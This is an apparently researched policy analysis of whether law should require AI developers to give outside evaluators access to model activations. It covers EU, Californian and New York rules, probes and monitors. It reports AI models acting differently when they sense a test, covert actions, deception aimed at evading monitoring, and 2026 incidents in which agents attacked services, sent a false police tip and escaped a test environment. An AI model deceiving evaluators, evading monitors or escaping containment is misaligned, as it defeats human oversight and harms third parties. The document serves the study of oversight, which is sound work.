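The Commission's page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, Apple, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code, as it explained in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*. Other companies have the same duties under the Act but must show compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that refuses to sign is therefore not bound by the wording of Appendix 3.4 but can still face an Article 92 evaluation.

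*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) criticises the Code for specifying when companies must disclose something but letting them decide what is relevant. The phrase "as appropriate" similarly lets the company make the first judgement about access, and the AI Office can only question it afterwards.

### California, New York and federal law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies on disclosure. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks and use outside evaluators. With each new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require them to hire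 any.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and must warn an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

One type of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke the deception. A probe for deception might reveal such an incident. But the time limit for reporting starts when the company discovers the incident, so a company with a poor monitor may have less to report than one with a good monitor.

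*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should implement SB 53, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own practices while government bodies verify the claims. It leaves several questions open, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how the state should sort incident reports. It also says that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. For now, officials can compare a company's framework with its incident reports, but SB 53 gives them no right to run a probe on the model to check whether the company described it correctly.

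SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Singer and colleagues. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. This law does not entitle outsiders to access weights or activations either.

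At the federal level, Apollo Research suggests using sections 1533 and 1535 of the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence law, to introduce standard evaluations for frontier AI that the government buys for high-stakes uses. A government buyer can require activation access in its contract. This gives the government bargaining power but no right of inspection, because the company can decline the contract, and it helps only with models the government wants to buy.

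### Government institutes that test by agreement

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, rely on developers' cooperation. In August 2024 CAISI, then named the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Access before release doesn't necessarily include activations, since an institute can test an unreleased model entirely through an API.

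The company can also change its mind. Anthropic gave UK AISI no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, as Martino Lena notes, and committed to embedding outside evaluators only a few days later. She argues that regulators should do what is now left to good faith and commercial incentives.

Voluntary arrangements can let an institute do things that no statute provides for, such as red-teaming Anthropic's probe-based safeguards. An institute that wants to read activations has to negotiate specifically for that access, as a private auditor does.

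### Open weights, deployers and devices

With an open-weight model, nobody needs a legal right to activations. Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, a developer can give evaluators access by making the model publicly available for download. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer still has the duties of Article 55, because the Act's open-source exemptions do not cover such models. Under the Code, the developer no longer has to protect the weights from theft once it publishes them.

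The Commission could therefore download the model and compute activations for its own prompts without asking anyone. Activations from real use are harder to get because they are on many different hosts' machines. Articles 91 and 92 are directed at the model's provider, and a company that hosts an unmodified copy is normally not the provider. Companies that fine-tune a model become providers only in exceptional cases, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A recall would also leave every downloaded copy in place.

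A deployer that builds on a closed model has a right to documentation about the model's capabilities and limits, but not to its activations. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that the deployer can complain to the Commission if it thinks the provider has broken Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act. None of those articles requires a provider to share activations with customers, so a deployer such as an insurer could not use the channel to get them. If the insurer's complaint about a serious risk led to an evaluation, the Commission, rather than the insurer, would see the model's internals.

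Models on phones mostly fall below the threshold for systemic risk. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. If Apple had trained its phone model of 3 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the total would be

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 2.7 × 10²³

or about one thirty-seventh of 10²⁵. The Commission could still evaluate such a model to check the lighter duties that apply to all general-purpose models. It would examine a copy from the provider, because Article 92 gives it no access to customers' phones.

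End users in the EU may be able to obtain a monitor's output, if not the activations themselves. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Activations are usually discarded once the model has answered, so there would be nothing to copy. A stored misuse flag probably counts as personal data because it is a judgement about a person's account, but the company could object that disclosing it would reveal trade secrets or help people evade the monitor.

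## Should regulation require activation access for outside oversight?

The European Commission is the only outside overseer with a firm legal right to a closed model's activations. The evidence supports extending such a right to evaluators who test the most capable closed models for deception, because a model that recognises a test can produce misleading text, however much of it the evaluators read. The evidence does not yet support a general duty to monitor daily traffic using activations. When a model runs on a private person's machine, there may be nobody the law could usefully require to provide access or do the monitoring.

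### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, made the fullest case for requiring activation access in May 2026. Their argument starts from evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use and adapt its behaviour. If a model behaves better when its input looks like a test, evaluators will underestimate how badly it behaves in real use.

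Apollo Research, working with OpenAI, edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 to measure how speculation about being tested affects the model's behavior. Removing passages with such speculation raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a second comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary API customers can't run this experiment because they can't edit a model's raw reasoning. The experiment doesn't require activations, so on its own it only supports requiring access to the chain of thought.

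The case for requiring activation access depends on models being aware of tests without saying so in their transcripts. The main evidence is from Claude Mythos Preview, where Anthropic measured rates of 6.5% for unspoken awareness and 0.8% for spoken awareness. If both rates apply to the same runs, an evaluator who read 1,000 transcripts would find about 8 that mention a test and miss about 65 others with apparent unspoken awareness.

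Anthropic got the higher figure using probes built from contrasting sets of prompts and an activation verbalizer, which translates activations into a description in words. In separate work, it used natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words and then try to reconstruct it from the description. With these, Anthropic found signs of awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it.

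None of these tools reads a model's thoughts directly, and false alarms could account for much of a figure as low as 6.5%. Suppose that the model is silently aware in a share π of runs, and that the tools flag a share t of those and a share f of the others. The share they flag in total is

flagged = π·t + (1 − π)·f

With t = 80%, a total of 6.5% means that π is about 7% if f = 1%, but only 2% if f = 5%. Apollo Research's account gives neither error rate. Even the best probe in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* was unreliable, which is a reason for caution. Still, a true rate of 2% would be more than double the rate that appears in the text. Outsiders also need activations to check the error rates, so doubts about Anthropic's figure are a reason to give them access.

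Anthropic also tested whether the awareness affects behaviour. It suppressed the internal directions associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. A simple way to suppress a direction v, where v has length 1, is to replace each activation h with

h′ = h − (v·h)v

so that nothing in h′ points along v any more. This is called steering. An evaluator who wants to repeat the test must be able to change activations as well as read them. They should also suppress a few random directions by the same amount, because any large disturbance might make a model behave worse.

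Apollo Research therefore makes three recommendations. Evaluators should get intermediate activations, raw chains of thought, the ability to fine-tune, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. If a company steers its own model during tests, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. Outside evaluators should also have the same level of access as the company's own evaluators, unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it. Apollo Research says activations should be provided "by default" wherever someone can reasonably suspect evaluation awareness. Since it also tells evaluators to assume that awareness is always present, the default would cover practically every frontier model.

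As an evaluator, Apollo Research would benefit from such a rule, but others have described the same dependence on companies. In an Axios interview about safety testing, Chan said that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator in that position may hesitate to ask for activations or to publish what they reveal. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators and companies understand about the companies' systems, but part of that gap remains when the company reads activations and the evaluator can't.

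### Theft, secrets, privacy and cost

RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* summarises a May meeting of about 40 experts from frontier developers, evaluation organisations, cybersecurity and policy. They considered API access increasingly inadequate and thought evaluators might need to see models' internal representations. They also warned of security holes, exposed trade secrets and malicious misuse, and wanted access to stay proportionate to the aim of each evaluation.

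Evaluators can read activations without holding the weights. Theft is therefore a weaker objection to this access than to the other kinds of access on Apollo Research's list. For instance, a criminal who stole a login to a version with few safeguards would have a dangerous tool. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes a related point about fine-tuning and models without safety training. Evaluators who have these can be more confident that they haven't missed an ability an attacker could exploit, but only as long as nobody steals the weights and gains the same advantage. A legislator could therefore grant activation access without granting everything else that "white-box" covers.

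Trade secrets are harder to protect, because people remember what they see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), evaluators saw confidential evidence of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR says had several plausible interpretations. Secrecy is therefore a much stronger reason to limit what evaluators publish than to limit what they see.

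An evaluator can avoid most of the privacy problem by using test prompts instead of real conversations. Activations can reveal the text that produced them, so the law should protect activations from real conversations as strictly as the conversations themselves. An investigator should be allowed to replay a conversation through the model only if they are entitled to read it.

After an incident, investigators may have nothing left to replay. US state laws require developers to report incidents, but LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that they don't specify what evidence developers must keep. A useful rule would require them to keep the model checkpoint and the full text of the affected conversations, including hidden instructions and tool results. The text of 10,000 agent transcripts of 100,000 tokens each takes up about 4 GB, compared with 16 TB for one layer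 of activations from a model as wide as Llama-3.3-70B. Even this rule would conflict with contracts that promise customers zero data retention, so legislators would have to decide whether an incident overrides them.

Computation is a small part of the cost to developers. Replaying those billion tokens through a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations. A chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about 97 hours, which costs a few hundred dollars at a rental price of a few dollars an hour. A model ten times the size would cost ten times as much, still far less than the roughly $400,000 worth of model use that OpenAI gave the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Engineers, secure workspaces and staff time to answer questions cost more. These costs would be hardest for small developers to bear, which is a good reason to limit a requirement to the few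 companies that build frontier models.

### Are probes good enough to write into law?

The most serious technical objection is that probes often fail on behaviour unlike their training examples, as Goyal and colleagues' detectors did on new kinds of lie. Nobody has a complete answer to this. Only evaluators with activation access can look for new signals and test probes on new behaviour, but even they may find nothing in a model that is deceiving them. A regulator should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to investigate and give little weight to the absence of one.

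Goyal and colleagues also found that layers beyond the first usually added little. This supports requiring developers to provide activations from only one or two layers at first, and from others when the evaluator can show a need. For questions about outputs, such as whether a model approves loans fairly, there is no reason to require activations.

A statute that named probes could also become outdated quickly. The experts at the RUSI meeting concluded that a shared framework for access should come before a definitive regulatory model. But legislators can require access "sufficient to test whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test" and let a regulator specify the techniques in guidance it revises every year. The guidelines that Apollo Research wants for the EU's Code of Practice would work similarly.

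Requiring models to pass a deception probe before release could make the probe less reliable, because developers would gain by training their models until it stopped raising alarms. A model trained this way might become honest, or it might keep deceiving people while its activations moved away from the direction the probe reads. Apollo Research says that training suppresses the signal in activations less easily than it changes outputs, but suppression is still possible. Evaluators should therefore keep some of their probes secret, and the rules should forbid developers from training against them. Bucknall and colleagues found that current arrangements protect evaluators' private information particularly poorly, so keeping probes secret would require better protections.

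### What companies and governments propose

Developers' public proposals support outside evaluation but are vague about how much access evaluators should get. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, proposes that every frontier developer engage at least one independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the company's tests and risk reports. It calls on governments and industry to ensure that evaluators have "sufficient access" to models. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the evaluator could not have financial ties to the company, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. That system would also help outside evaluators get access to activations, because a company that chooses its own evaluator can pick one that never asks for them.

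Anthropic's chief executive went further in the autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company to giving embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access, and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. The evaluators would report incidents, examine training as well as finished models, and check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for legislation: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace of development at the frontier.

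The November outline would let American states pass stricter laws in most areas, and compliance would not shield companies from liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly supports the liability provision, although he considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. The provision would matter if access to activations became mandatory, because without it a company whose model had caused harm might defend itself in court with a clean probe result.

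Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers, argues that no new law is necessary. Under its proposal, the government would choose which risks to test, outside evaluators would build and run the tests, and developers would sign formal access agreements before release. This could start immediately, and several developers already have such agreements with CAISI. The White House has also chosen a voluntary approach. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Voluntary agreements are quick and let the parties try out methods before a legislature writes them into law. But a company can refuse access when it matters most. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving UK AISI access.

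Hungary wants public officials, or experts they appoint, to oversee frontier AI. Its minister for science and technology, Zoltán Tanács, said in Brussels on 1 December that companies' voluntary commitments are not enough. The journalist Márton Bede (2026) reports in *Tanács Zoltán* that Hungary published an informal discussion paper in October proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. The team would assess a model's risks during development and testing and, if necessary, slow or stop its development. Bede's report doesn't mention activations, but the proposal would address a weakness of most access schemes, in which evaluators who discover a danger can only report it.

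FAST would need people with rare skills. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that just over 40 people work in the Office's AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Three experts at each of five companies would be 15 people, more than a third the size of that unit. FAST could assign the same experts to several companies, but they would then be less able to follow training as it happens.

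### How the designs compare

A law could require several things besides activation access itself. The table shows whom each design would bind, depending on where the model runs.

| Duty | Closed model behind an API | Open-weight model | Model on a phone or laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provide activations on request | The developer | Unnecessary for the published weights | The maker of a built-in model |
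| Give outsiders the same access as internal evaluators | The developer | The developer, mainly before release | The maker, mainly before release |
| Run an approved probe and return scores | The developer or host | Commercial hosts | The maker, if devices send reports |
| Admit embedded evaluators | The developer | The developer, for its own work | The maker, for its own work |
| Provide more data and computing power | The developer | The developer, or a public laboratory | The maker, for test devices |
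| Monitor effectively by any method | The developer or host | Commercial hosts | The maker, but not a user who installs a model |

A duty to provide activations on request is the simplest to write, but a developer could comply slowly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the problem in a proposed framework built around a mandatory evaluation by CAISI before release. CAISI could not block the release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Time spent setting up activation access would reduce the time left for testing, so the evaluation period should start only when the access works. The paper also suggests that with only about five frontier developers, a government evaluator might be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors.

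A parity rule gives outside evaluators the same access as the company's own team, so it doesn't have to name a technique. If the team starts to use something better than probes, evaluators get access to that too. The company would also have to explain any difference in access, which is fair because it knows its own tools. But a developer that never examined its model's internals would not have to give outsiders any access to them, and one that did might be tempted to stop, or to classify the work as research. Apollo Research's combination of parity with a minimum list of required access fixes most of this, because a careless company would still have to provide activations.

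Requiring only probe scores, with a limit on the number of probes, protects the model better than requiring activations, and daily totals would suit monitoring between visits. But a score measures only what the probe was trained to detect. With scores alone, an evaluator could not steer the model or look for a form of deception that nobody has labelled, which Apollo Research argues is the main purpose of access.

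Embedded evaluators learn things that activations can't reveal, such as whether a company ignores its alarms. Embedding complements activation access, but "employee-like access" may not include activations, so a law that provides for embedded evaluators should explicitly grant them activation access too.

More data or computing power can sometimes replace activations, as extra transcripts nearly did for Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors. For evaluation awareness the exchange breaks down, as the o3 experiment illustrates. With 10,000 independent runs, an evaluator who measured a covert-action rate of 13.2% would have a typical error of

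√(0.132 × 0.868 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0034

or about a third of a percentage point. But the rate without the model's speculation about a test was 24.2%, 11 points higher. More transcripts from the same test would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

If regulation required effective monitoring by any method, companies could use whatever works best for each risk. OpenAI, for instance, has said that it used monitors of written reasoning to flag risky actions while it trained and evaluated its Astra model. A regulator could test the monitors with planted cases, but someone would still have to decide which cases to plant and what miss rate is acceptable. Martino Lena argues that access alone doesn't settle such questions, because companies often present value judgements as technical choices. For example, OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested Astra's abilities. This makes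 the tests less likely to miss an ability but more likely to credit the model with one it lacks. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which companies make such choices, so that companies have to explain each choice and others can compare them. Setting a probe's threshold is also a choice of this kind, so it would belong on the list.

These designs can work together. For a closed frontier model, a sensible law would set a minimum level of activation access for deception tests, give outside evaluators the same access as the company's own, and let a regulator update the list of techniques. The tests would run on the developer's machines and mostly use the evaluator's own prompts. For daily traffic, the evidence better supports a duty to monitor by any method, because a cascade of probes and text monitors works well for some risks and hasn't been shown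 to work for others.

### Keeping models monitorable

Some duties could apply to how a company builds a model. In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that capability gains must not come at the expense of scrutability. They point to several incidents in 2026. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had attacked the software service RubyGems in May. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of an outside company's test environment and hacked several companies.

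OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and relied on the model's alignment as the main safeguard. According to Martino Lena, the company said it would accept no further loss of monitorability. A law could make such a promise a condition of release. The developer would run the same monitoring tests on the old and new models, and if the monitors caught less on the new one, it would have to restore monitorability or show that another safeguard made up for the loss.

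This would be hard to measure, partly because monitors improve while models become harder to monitor. If last year's monitor caught 90% of planted cases in the old model and a better monitor catches 90% in the new one, the rate is the same but may now depend on a technique that only the developer has. The tests should therefore include a fixed public monitor as well as the company's best one. With activation access, evaluators could also check whether a case that both monitors missed had left a trace inside the model.

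A duty to build monitorable models would also apply to open-weight models, because a developer can test its model before publishing the weights. For these models, it would be more useful than a duty to monitor, which a developer can't fulfil on machines it doesn't control. Fine-tuning may undo the model's monitorability, but hosts that run the model unchanged would still benefit.

### Duties with nobody to bind

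Open weights weaken part of the argument that foreign companies would escape an access requirement. Scale AI says Chinese laboratories won't voluntarily give the United States access to their new models. If they publish the weights, American evaluators can compute every activation themselves, but only after release and without the training data or internal logs. The problem remains for closed Chinese models. A government could make access a condition of selling such a model to its citizens, but it could do little about one that a foreign company uses only internally.

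Commercial hosts of open models are easier to regulate. A law could require them to monitor for serious misuse by any effective method and to keep enough records for an investigator to replay an incident. It should probably apply only to hosts above a certain size, because those that sell the cheapest access have little money for engineering, and customers can move to a host in another country.

The same distinction applies to models on phones and laptops. The law can require Apple or Google to give evaluators a test version of a built-in model that outputs its activations, and this wouldn't involve collecting anything from customers' devices. If the owner installs the model, only the owner could comply with a monitoring duty. Enforcing that duty would mean inspecting private computers, which would intrude on everyone who runs such a model.
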